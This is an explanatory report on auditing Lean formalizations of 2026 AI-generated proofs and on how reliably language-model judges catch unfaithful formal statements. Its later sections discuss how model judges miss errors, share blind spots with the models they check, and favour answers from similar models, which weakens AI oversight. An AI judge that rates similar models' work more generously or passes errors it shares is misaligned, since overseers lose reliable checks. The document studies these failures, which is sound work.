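On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models had written, many with Lean code. Anyone who wanted to rely on the code first had to find out which theorem it proved. Mathematicians faced the same task with several other large AI proofs in 2026, including proofs of some of the best-known theorems in mathematics.

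### What the Lean code in OpenAI's release proves

Kevin Buzzard went through the release in his post on Xena. He says around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, although he later counts 290 theorems with code, which would be 40%. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. His example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The headline theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls that result an impressive achievement in itself.

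A Lean version of Corollary 5.4 can be faithful to Corollary 5.4, so these 38 cases aren't misformalizations. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published its papers while some formalizations were still incomplete. But a reader who sees a paper with Lean code may wrongly assume that Lean has checked the main result. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, complains in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that people considered the problems solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could look at the solutions.

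By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the Lean statement with the paper for many of the other papers with code. Buzzard has no reason to expect the comparisons to fail. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. That is weak evidence in favour of the code. About 60% of the papers had no code, so all three retractions would fall in that group by chance about one time in five.

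Mathematicians who build on the results have to do the comparison themselves. For *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), which extends some of OpenAI's October work, separate AI instances read the Lean code "to determine exactly what it formalizes".

### What determines the amount of reading

To audit a Lean theorem, a reviewer starts with its statement and looks up the definition of every name in it, then every name in those definitions, until the only names left come from a library that people have already reviewed. Lean's kernel checks the proof, so the reviewer's work depends on the number of lines of definitions between the statement and that library, not on the length of the proof.

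| Theorem | Lines of Lean in the proof | Definitions outside Mathlib that the statement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million, later 76,000 | None |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | No proof yet | Over 10,000 lines |

The last two figures, both from Buzzard, may not be comparable. The 5,600 figure for the classification counts the lines with the relevant definitions, but the file that states the classification imports more than 250,000 lines from outside Mathlib. The figure for the Hodge conjecture covers all the code outside Mathlib that the statement relies on. Some of that code may be proofs, which a reviewer can skip. Lean often requires proofs inside definitions. For example, anyone defining a group must prove that its multiplication is associative.

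### The Riemann hypothesis and the value of ζ(1)

The zeta function, ζ(s), equals zero at every negative even number, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

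They could do this so quickly because Alpöge had proved a statement that was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted. It amounts to this:

```
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
  riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The first condition, s ≠ 1, is needed because ζ(1) is undefined in ordinary mathematics, so Mathlib's function returns a default value there. The second condition excludes the negative even numbers, and the third requires s to be a zero of the function.

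Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the statement clause by clause, explains how the condition s ≠ 1 was added. David Loeffler, who wrote Mathlib's definition with Michael Stoll, first announced a version without it. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out that if Lean's default value at s = 1 were 0, that point would be a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would be false. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference. But the objection was good, and the reviewers raised it before anyone had a proof.

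A reviewer can trust `riemannZeta` without following its construction. Mathlib proves that the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a Mathlib proof of Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers that uses the same definitions. A wrong definition would probably have caused problems in that proof.

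Software therefore did most of the work in November. The community put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a private copy of Mathlib with an altered definition of `riemannZeta`.

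The release also proves a more general hypothesis about functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib defines these functions, but the statements about their zeros were written for the release, so people had to read them. The statements, including the one about ζ, take up about twenty lines in total. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to an explanation of why each of the five theorems has the meaning mathematicians intend.

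Even here, one wrong symbol could have made a statement false. Two of the theorems cover only zeros s with 0 < Re(s) < 1. If the first < in one of them had been ≤, the theorem would have covered a counterexample. One of the simplest L-functions, ζ(s)(1 − 2⁻ˢ), is zero at s = 2πi/log 2, or about 9.06i, which has real part 0.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof more than 99% shorter than the original, with about 76,000 lines in its most compact edition. Rubinstein notes that its theorem statements are identical to the original ones. A person still had the same twenty lines to read. However, the two proofs use different versions of Mathlib, and Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found differences in some lower-level definitions. He has not formally checked that the two versions of the statements are equivalent.

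### Finite simple groups: 5,600 lines of definitions

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes the theorem that sorts them into cyclic groups of prime order, alternating groups, groups of Lie type and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of this theorem in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents had produced the proof in 24 days under human direction.

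To state this in Lean, someone has to define every group on the list, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic ones. The definitions are in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard says he has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

That would be a poor argument for most theorems, because a statement that is too weak is easy to prove. It is much better for a classification. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by mistake. The real Monster, which is a finite simple group, would then be missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and no proof of it would pass the kernel.

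Proving the theorem doesn't rule out a list that is too long. If one definition were loose enough to include every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. A smaller mistake could add a few groups that don't belong, and the theorem would still be true unless it also required every group on the list to be simple. So a reviewer of Axiom's statement should worry most about definitions that include too many groups, particularly definitions of whole families.

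The sporadic groups can also be checked without reading how Tau Ceti constructs them. The classification implies that any simple group with the same number of elements as a sporadic group is isomorphic to it. A Lean proof that a group is simple and has the right number of elements would therefore confirm its definition. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) gives separate constructions of 15 of the 26 groups, not including the Monster, and proves both facts for them. If someone proved that Tau Ceti's versions of these 15 are isomorphic to Höhn's, nobody would need to read their definitions line by line.

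Otherwise a person has to read the code. The VeriContest reviewers took about seven minutes to read a typical specification of 26 lines, and at that pace 5,600 lines would take about 25 hours. That is very little time for a theorem whose original proof covers some 15,000 pages. But those reviewers missed many errors, and definitions of sporadic groups are surely harder to read than contest problems.

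The Hodge conjecture concerns spaces defined by polynomial equations. Stating it requires the cycle class map, a construction that Mathlib doesn't have. The Lean version is a proposed addition to the Formal Conjectures collection. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so its definitions lack the support that a proof gives those of the classification. An automated prover might expose a mistake that made the statement easy to prove or refute, as has often happened in that collection, but a mistake that left the statement hard could remain for years.

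### Navier–Stokes: a different argument for the same theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript and a Lean repository about these equations on 8 September 2026. The theorem is that solutions can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Scientific American reported that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness".

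Bastounis and colleagues object that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Their first example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the manuscript, which involves a smooth function F and a second function obtained by undoing a derivative of F in a fixed direction. In the written version, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F give a bound on the first m derivatives of the second function, but the closest Lean theorem needs bounds on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

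The difference comes from the method. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole numbers k, so the terms must shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. The written proof makes them shrink like 1/|k|³, which is just enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof makes them shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires another derivative and so gives a weaker lemma.

In the second example, the manuscript bounds a term involving the fluid's pressure by an expression that depends on one measure of the velocity. The Lean proof uses different inequalities, and its bound also depends on how fast the velocity changes in space. Neither bound can simply replace the other.

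Both mismatches are real, but they are in the middle of the argument. If the Lean version of a lemma had been false, the kernel would have rejected its proof, and if it had been too weak for its purpose, a later step would have failed. A checked proof of the right statement establishes that statement, whatever route the proof takes. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is.

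They argue that Lean hasn't checked the written proof, and they give a simple example of why this matters. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is claimed to be never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. This factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 but p(0) is 1. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof of the claim, although the argument the user supplied is still wrong.

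When a model revises a proof until Lean accepts it, nothing requires it to keep the original argument. Sometimes the argument should change; for example, Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one part of the classification of finite simple groups, and their Lean proof uses a different one.

The mismatch does matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives, because they can't cite the Lean proof for that version. OpenAI's description of the code could mislead them, since "formalizations of the results presented in" the manuscript could mean the main theorems or every numbered result. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier--Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), on related equations, avoids this ambiguity by stating that Lean has verified both parts of the theorem, but that the formal proof follows the written one at some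 steps and differs from it at others.

A reviewer looking for a mismatch of statements would have to compare the final theorem with the prize problem it is said to settle. OpenAI's theorem, for example, allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The official problem description has four versions, and the two that ask for a proof of blow-up allow such a force. A reviewer who thinks the problem is about a fluid with no outside force might mistake this for an error.

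### Connes's rigidity conjecture

A dispute in August 2026 was about definitions, so it bears more directly on whether a formal statement is faithful. Every infinite group has an associated object, its group von Neumann algebra, which usually retains only part of the information about the group. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that the algebra retains everything for groups that meet two conditions, so that no two different groups of this kind have the same algebra. The first condition, ICC, is that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The second, property (T), restricts how the group can act on certain spaces.

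On 1 August OpenAI announced a counterexample to Connes's conjecture, with a Lean proof. J. L. Nielsen then objected that OpenAI's formal definitions did not correctly express the conjecture. A wrong definition could make the formal theorem true but irrelevant to the conjecture. For example, if the Lean definition of property (T) were so loose that every group had the property, the theorem would follow from Connes's 1976 result that infinitely many different ICC groups have the same algebra.

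Later work confirms that the conjecture is false. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives a different pair of groups, found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou had a draft of the proof before OpenAI's announcement, and also describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras* gives another pair. OpenAI's theorem goes further by giving an infinite family of different groups that all have the same algebra. The reference site MathWorld accepts that family as the answer to a further question in the field.

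None of this settles Nielsen's objection. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that the company advertises. Zhou's groups support the claim that the conjecture is false, but they would support it equally well if OpenAI's Lean definitions were wrong. The one assessment of this proof that Sienicki and Sienicki examined found the main construction sound on paper, which doesn't show that the Lean definitions are faithful. Until someone compares those definitions directly with the standard ones, it is too early to say whether Nielsen found an error or raised a false alarm.

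Another of the August results did produce a clear false alarm. A reviewer of a proof about quantum games reported an error in a condition on the average probability of losing a round. The manuscript wrote "losing" as a bar over the symbol for winning. The software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer read the condition as being about winning and correctly concluded that the argument failed under that condition. The reviewer withdrew the objection after someone looked at the typeset page. A reviewer who compares Lean code with extracted text could make the same mistake.

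### How much attention each proof received

Within a day of the Riemann announcement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof. OpenAI's ten August results had received 18 assessments in total by the end of that month. Three of them, including the Connes result, had only one each. More than a month after the October release, no one had systematically checked the statements in most of its code.

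The famous cases are a poor guide to routine review. There are only a handful, and experts had strong reasons to look for mistakes in them. Mathematicians have also spent decades agreeing on what statements such as the Riemann hypothesis say, whereas a specification for new software may have no accepted version to check it against. Nobody planted errors in the famous cases or counted how many the reviewers missed, so these cases don't provide a detection rate.

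## How well do model judges detect unfaithful statements?

Most machine-written statements have no human readers, so developers often ask another language model whether a statement is faithful. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the better judges usually caught between two thirds and nine tenths of the errors, but one recent judge caught only about a quarter of the errors in a set of undergraduate mathematics statements. Judges also reject some faithful statements, and as models write fewer unfaithful ones, these false alarms become most of what a judge flags.

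### How the main kinds of judge work

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, give an example of a wrong translation that is useful for comparing the methods. In a Chinese university entrance problem, Sₙ is the sum of the first n terms of a sequence, and 2Sₙ/n + n = 2aₙ + 1. The task is to prove that the sequence is arithmetic, which means that each term exceeds the previous one by the same amount d. The model Kimina-Autoformalizer wrote roughly this:

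```
theorem arithmetic (a : ℕ → ℝ)
    (ha : ∃ d, ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n + d)
    (h : ∀ n, 2 * (∑ i in Finset.range n, a i) / n + n
      = 2 * a n + 1) :
    ∃ d, ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n + d
```

The hypothesis `ha` is the same as the conclusion, so the theorem is trivial.

The simplest judge reads the source and the Lean statement together and gives a yes-or-no answer or a grade. Zhang and colleagues ask for a grade from 0 to 10. They instruct the judge to compare quantifiers, hypotheses and number types, tolerate small differences in implementation, and reject placeholders such as a definition that is always true. In the example, the judge has to detect that `ha` repeats the last line.

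Another method is to have a model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language, then compare the result with the source. Here the translation might begin "Let a be an arithmetic sequence", which obviously doesn't belong in the problem. But a fluent translation can hide an error. `Finset.range n` runs from 0 to n − 1, so the sum includes a₀ and leaves out aₙ. A translator could reasonably call this "the sum of the first n terms", as the source does, which would hide the mismatch in numbering. A faithful statement can also look wrong if the translation uses unfamiliar words.

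Yu and colleagues' own judge, LeanScorer, uses one model call to split the source into its conditions and conclusions. A second call compares each part with the Lean statement and rates it a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency. A statement whose parts all match perfectly scores 1, and any major inconsistency brings the score to 0. The penalty for minor inconsistencies grows with their number. If a source has four parts and one has a minor inconsistency, the score is 3/4 × 0.9 = 0.675, which is high enough to pass Yu and colleagues' threshold of 0.6. With two minor inconsistencies, the score is 2/4 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the judge rejects the statement.

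This procedure makes it harder to overlook a dropped condition, but because it starts from the source, it can miss an extra hypothesis such as `ha`, which corresponds to no part of the source. It can also miss errors in how the parts fit together. Yu and colleagues found that LeanScorer occasionally accepted statements whose final claim was just `True`, because the right conditions and conclusion appeared somewhere in the text.

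Some developers train a model specifically for judging. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains general models on pairs of source text and Lean statement that experts have labelled. The reinforcement learning stage uses 4,000 pairs, and the model earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and its answer has the required format, and 0 otherwise. FormalAlign, an earlier system, trains one model both to translate and to give matching pairs similar internal representations. Its score combines the probability the model assigns to the formal statement, given the source, with the similarity of the two representations.

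Developers can also require several judges to accept a statement. Zhang and colleagues required a grade of at least 9 from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second judge could catch errors that the first one misses, but Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so adding it changed only 17 verdicts.

### Results for models from 2024 and 2025

Yu and colleagues compared three procedures, all using DeepSeek-V3, with human labels on translated exam problems. The table converts their scores into results per 100 faithful statements in the sample.

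| Procedure | Faithful statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct yes or no | 100 | 37 |
| Translating back and comparing | 50 | 4 |
| LeanScorer | 89 | 6 |

LeanScorer removed about 85% of the errors that the direct judge let through, while rejecting 11% of the faithful statements. Translating back let through slightly fewer errors but rejected half of the faithful statements, which makes it impractical for most purposes.

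The choice of model matters at least as much as the procedure. Peng and colleagues gave direct judges 250 faithful pairs and 250 wrong ones:

| Judge | Wrong pairs flagged | Faithful pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a critic | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.4% | 8.4% |
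| Qwen2.5-32B, trained as a critic | 83.6% | 39.6% |

GPT-4o (2024) missed most of the errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) caught most of them with the same false-alarm rate. Reinforcement learning also helped models catch more errors, but partly by making them more likely to reject any statement, faithful or not. For Qwen2.5-32B, the additional false alarms outweighed the additional errors caught, and accuracy fell from 73% to 72%.

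All these detection rates are somewhat inflated, because 50 of the 250 wrong pairs don't compile and came with the compiler's error messages. If Gemini caught all 50, it caught 157 of the other 200, or 79%. On the same assumption, GPT-4o caught only a quarter of those 200, which are the errors a reviewer would face.

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConsistencyCheck, a larger test with 859 expert-labelled items, and reports each judge's accuracy, precision and recall. The false-alarm rates below are one minus recall, where recall is the share of faithful statements that the judge accepted. The detection rates are rough estimates from all three scores.

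| Judge | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Detection rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 3% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.9% | 12% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 17% | 80% |
| CriticLean-14B | 79.1% | 13% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1% | 21% | 75% |
| QwQ-32B | 77.9% | 5% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.2% | 7% | 50% |

Gemini was the most accurate judge but probably missed more errors than GPT-5. Most of the statements were faithful, so a judge that tended to accept statements scored well. Gemini might suit someone building a benchmark, but there is good reason to prefer GPT-5 for verifying safety-critical software.

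The labels are also open to dispute. Chen and colleagues' experts found semantic errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements, less than half the share that Ospanov and colleagues reported when they included mild simplifications. Whether a judge is right to reject a mild simplification depends on which group's standard is used.

Model judges are better at estimating a system's average quality than at determining whether a particular statement is faithful. For translations by Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-235B judged 87.7% faithful on miniF2F and 65.6% on ProofNet, while human reviewers judged 86.1% and 69.4% faithful. The totals are close because the judge's missed errors and false alarms partly cancel out.

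### Why agreement on 54 of 59 is a weak test

Zhang and colleagues' two-judge rule agreed with the human majority on 54 (92%) of the random sample of 59 translations by Aristotle, and LeanScorer agreed on 45 (76%). The two-judge rule's result isn't strong evidence that it works well, because a judge that rejected the six translations that didn't compile and accepted all the others would have agreed with the majority on 53. People accepted 47 of the translations that compiled.

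That leaves only six wrong statements for a judge to find:

| | Two judges | LeanScorer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong compiling statements caught | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Faithful statements rejected | 3 of 47 | 11 of 47 |

The methods differ mainly in how often they raise false alarms. That difference doesn't show that using two direct judges is better than splitting the source into parts, because LeanScorer ran on an older model, DeepSeek-V3.

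The GPT-5.2 agent's translations are a better test because they contain many more errors. People confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections (81%), and an expert who checked 70 of the acceptances confirmed 67 (96%). If the unchecked acceptances were equally reliable, the two judges caught about 90% of the agent's errors and rejected about 9% of its faithful statements. People also confirmed 10 of the 13 rejections of Aristotle's translations (77%), but six of those ten translations didn't compile. People confirmed four of the seven rejections that depended on the judges.

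In one of the false alarms, the agent translated the claim that every contractible space, one that can shrink continuously to a point, is connected and has trivial homotopy groups. It used Mathlib's definitions of these terms. All four people who scored the translation accepted it, and GPT-5.2 gave it 9, but Gemini gave it 5, so the rule rejected it.

### What a judge missed when software ran the specifications

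For programs, researchers can check a judge against test results instead of human opinions. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 527 Verus specifications it had written, all of which compiled. The judge saw the contest problem, a few of the website's test cases with their Verus versions, and the specification.

| | Failed at least one test | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 49 | 310 |
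| Judge rejected | 142 | 26 |

The judge missed 49 of the 191 specifications that failed, or 26%. For each one, the evaluator had an example that the specification handled wrongly. Of the 359 specifications that the judge accepted, 14% were wrong, which is a high rate for anyone planning to use the accepted ones without further checks.

The comparison gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether the judge missed mostly weak or mostly strong specifications. The weak ones seem harder to judge by reading, because the judge has to think of a wrong answer that the specification accepts, such as the pair (3, 6) in the problem about common factors. The sample test cases wouldn't help, since a correct specification should accept them all.

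Some of the 26 apparent false alarms may be real errors that the tests missed. Even if all 26 were false alarms, 85% of the judge's rejections would be correct. The 26% miss rate may be specific to a model judging its own work, since the writer and the judge could share blind spots.

### What newer judges achieve

Results for newer models are mixed and depend heavily on the kind of mathematics. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) tested two model judges against human labels. GPT-5.4-mini compared each formal statement with its source sentence, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whole outputs.

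| Data | GPT-5.4-mini: errors missed | GPT-5.4-mini: false alarms | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: errors missed | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (Lean) | 9.8% | 5.3% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| ProofNet (Lean) | 73.3% | 0.6% | 72.1% | 2.9% |
| e-SNLI (Isabelle) | 24.7% | 6.8% | 39.2% | 16.4% |

Both judges did well on miniF2F's school competition problems but missed nearly three quarters of the errors in ProofNet's undergraduate exercises. Undergraduate mathematics relies more on library definitions, which may explain the gap. GPT-5.4-mini still agreed with the human labels on 90.5% of ProofNet, because most of the statements were faithful and it accepted nearly all of them. Both judges are small, cheap models, so the figures probably understate what the best current models can do.

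Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger combination of models, in which Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each translation with access to Lean and the textbooks, and GPT-6.1 Sol then checked that review and settled disagreements. They tested it on 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. It caught 47 of the 57 translations that a majority of human labellers had judged unfaithful (82%), and flagged four of the 12 that the majority had judged faithful. Two of those four contained errors that the majority had missed.

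These cases were hard because the sample excluded everything GPT-5.2 had accepted. When two of the three human reviewers agreed, the models gave the same verdict 84% to 91% of the time, compared with 77% to 84% for the third reviewer. So the best model judges seem to be about as reliable as one human reviewer on these cases.

Claude Opus 5.5 had correctly flagged seven of the ten missed errors, but the second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, overruled it. Counting a flag from either model raises the number of errors caught to 54 of 57, but it also flags seven of the 12 faithful translations.

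Newer models can also find errors that experts overlooked, as they did in AnnalsChallenge. But an audit that lists only the errors found doesn't show what share of errors the models missed.

### What share of rejections are real errors?

How far to trust a rejection depends on the writer as well as the judge. Let e be the share of statements that are wrong, m the judge's miss rate, and f its false-alarm rate. The judge catches a share 1 − m of the wrong statements, so the real errors it flags make up e(1 − m) of all statements. It also flags a share f of the faithful ones, which make up 1 − e of the total, and this adds (1 − e)f. The share of rejections that are real errors is therefore

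e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose the judge misses 10% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of faithful statements, so m = f = 10%. For 1,000 statements, the results would be:

| Wrong statements | Errors flagged | Faithful statements flagged | Share of flags that are real errors | Errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 70 | 79% | 30 |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 |
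| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 |

The judge is equally good in every row. Only the writer has improved, and flags that were mostly right have become mostly wrong.

This probably explains much of the drop in the share of GPT-5.2's rejections that were correct. People had confirmed 83% of its rejections of the older agent's work, but only four of its 54 rejections of work by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 found real errors. Its estimated false-alarm rate was 8% for the older agent and at least 11% to 12% for the newer models, an increase far too small to account for the drop.

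The other 50 rejections show several kinds of false alarm. According to the model review, 20 were of correct statements in an unusual form, and 11 involved defective benchmark statements. In four of those 11, the textbook's own statement was false as written. In another ten, GPT-5.2 rejected one model's statement but accepted an essentially identical one from the other model. One such pair matched word for word but received grades of 10 and 2. In the last nine, GPT-5.2 gave a mathematically wrong reason. For example, GPT-6 Astra had written a three-element cycle as a product of two swaps, and GPT-5.2 objected that the product was the inverse of the cycle. Lean confirmed that it was the cycle itself. Even the inverse would have been acceptable, because the exercise was about the group that the cycle helps to generate, and the inverse generates the same group.

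Simple remedies helped only a little. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade each rejected statement five more times, 37 of the 50 false alarms remained, and it accepted two of the four real errors most of the time. Requiring Claude Sonnet 5 to reject the statement as well kept all four errors and removed 20 false alarms, which raised the share of real errors among the rejected statements from 7% to 12%. Giving GPT-5.2 the relevant Mathlib definitions did not change its verdicts on 16 rejected translations that people had judged faithful, and it accepted the same eight either way.

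### If a person reads only the flagged statements

A judge whose flags are mostly wrong can still save a lot of work. In the last row of the table, the 108 flagged statements include nine of the ten errors, so a person who reads only those statements will see one error for every 12 read, compared with one for every 100 without the judge.

A person who reads the statements flagged by a model judge may still miss the errors in them. If the judge flags 90% of the errors and human reviewers catch 60% of the errors they read, the combined process catches 54%. At the 43% detection rate estimated for VeriContest's reviewers, it would catch 39%. Reading only flagged statements therefore finds slightly fewer errors than reading everything with the same care, though it may find more if the reviewer uses the time saved to read more closely.

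False alarms could also make reviewers less careful. A reviewer who finds that 11 out of 12 flags are wrong may start dismissing flags quickly, particularly if the judge's explanations are sometimes nonsense. No study covered here measures how reviewers of formal statements respond to a long run of false alarms.

When software automatically revises flagged statements, a false alarm can turn a correct statement into a wrong one. Xu and colleagues had a model revise statements until the prover and all the judges accepted them or the attempts ran out. On ProofNet, 16% of the problems that people checked began with a correct draft that the prover or a judge rejected, though none of these ended up wrong. On e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences that they translated into Isabelle, 24% began with such a draft. Revision fixed wrong statements in 16% of the e-SNLI problems but made correct statements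 wrong in 8%. In one case the model added the premise that someone was human, which was plausible but not in the source, and the judge didn't flag it.

A judge can also miss most errors even when a relatively high share of its flags are correct. Suppose 1% of statements are wrong and the judge has GPT-5.4-mini's rates on ProofNet. About 31% of its flags would be real errors, nearly four times the share in the example above. A person who read only the flagged statements would find the flags fairly reliable but would miss 73% of the errors.

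To find out how many errors a judge misses, someone has to check statements that it accepted. Missed errors get harder to find as the writer improves. In the example with ten errors in 1,000 statements, the judge accepts 892 statements, and one of them is wrong. A random sample of 100 accepted statements would include the wrong one only about 11% of the time.

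## Do the model that writes and the model that judges miss the same errors?

A second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two model judges each miss 20% of wrong statements. If their misses are independent, only 4% of wrong statements get past both judges (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), but if they miss exactly the same statements, 20% still do.

Real pairs of judges usually fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share m of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

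m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, so 12% of the errors get past both judges.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both judges miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

A judge with different blind spots isn't necessarily the better partner, because its own miss rate matters too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general formula for judges that miss different shares p and q:

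pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose the first judge misses 20% of the errors. If a second judge also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, then 12% of the errors get past both. If the second judge instead misses 40%, but the correlation is 0.25, about 13% get past both.

The same arithmetic applies to the model that writes and the model that judges. Suppose each misinterprets 20% of the source sentences, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both then misinterpret the same 12% of sentences, so the judge misinterprets 60% of those the writer got wrong. If their errors were uncorrelated, the judge would misinterpret only 20% of them.

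### How similar are different models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They actually picked the same one 60% of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, models that both erred agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

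Shared errors affect how models grade each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This method overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of overlapping mistakes called CAPA. Like Cohen's kappa, it adjusts for chance, so 0 means that two models agree as much as independent models of the same accuracy would. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B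 as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

Studies from 2026 report the correlation ρ itself, which is more useful for judges that only accept or reject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on two sets of questions. The average correlation between errors on the two sets was 0.53 and 0.40 for models from the same family, and 0.46 and 0.38 for models from different families. Choosing a judge from a different family therefore lowered the correlation only slightly.

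Gorbett and colleagues found a bigger drop in correlation but almost no practical benefit. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of each of 15 open-weight models to predict whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered more.

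Adding many judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

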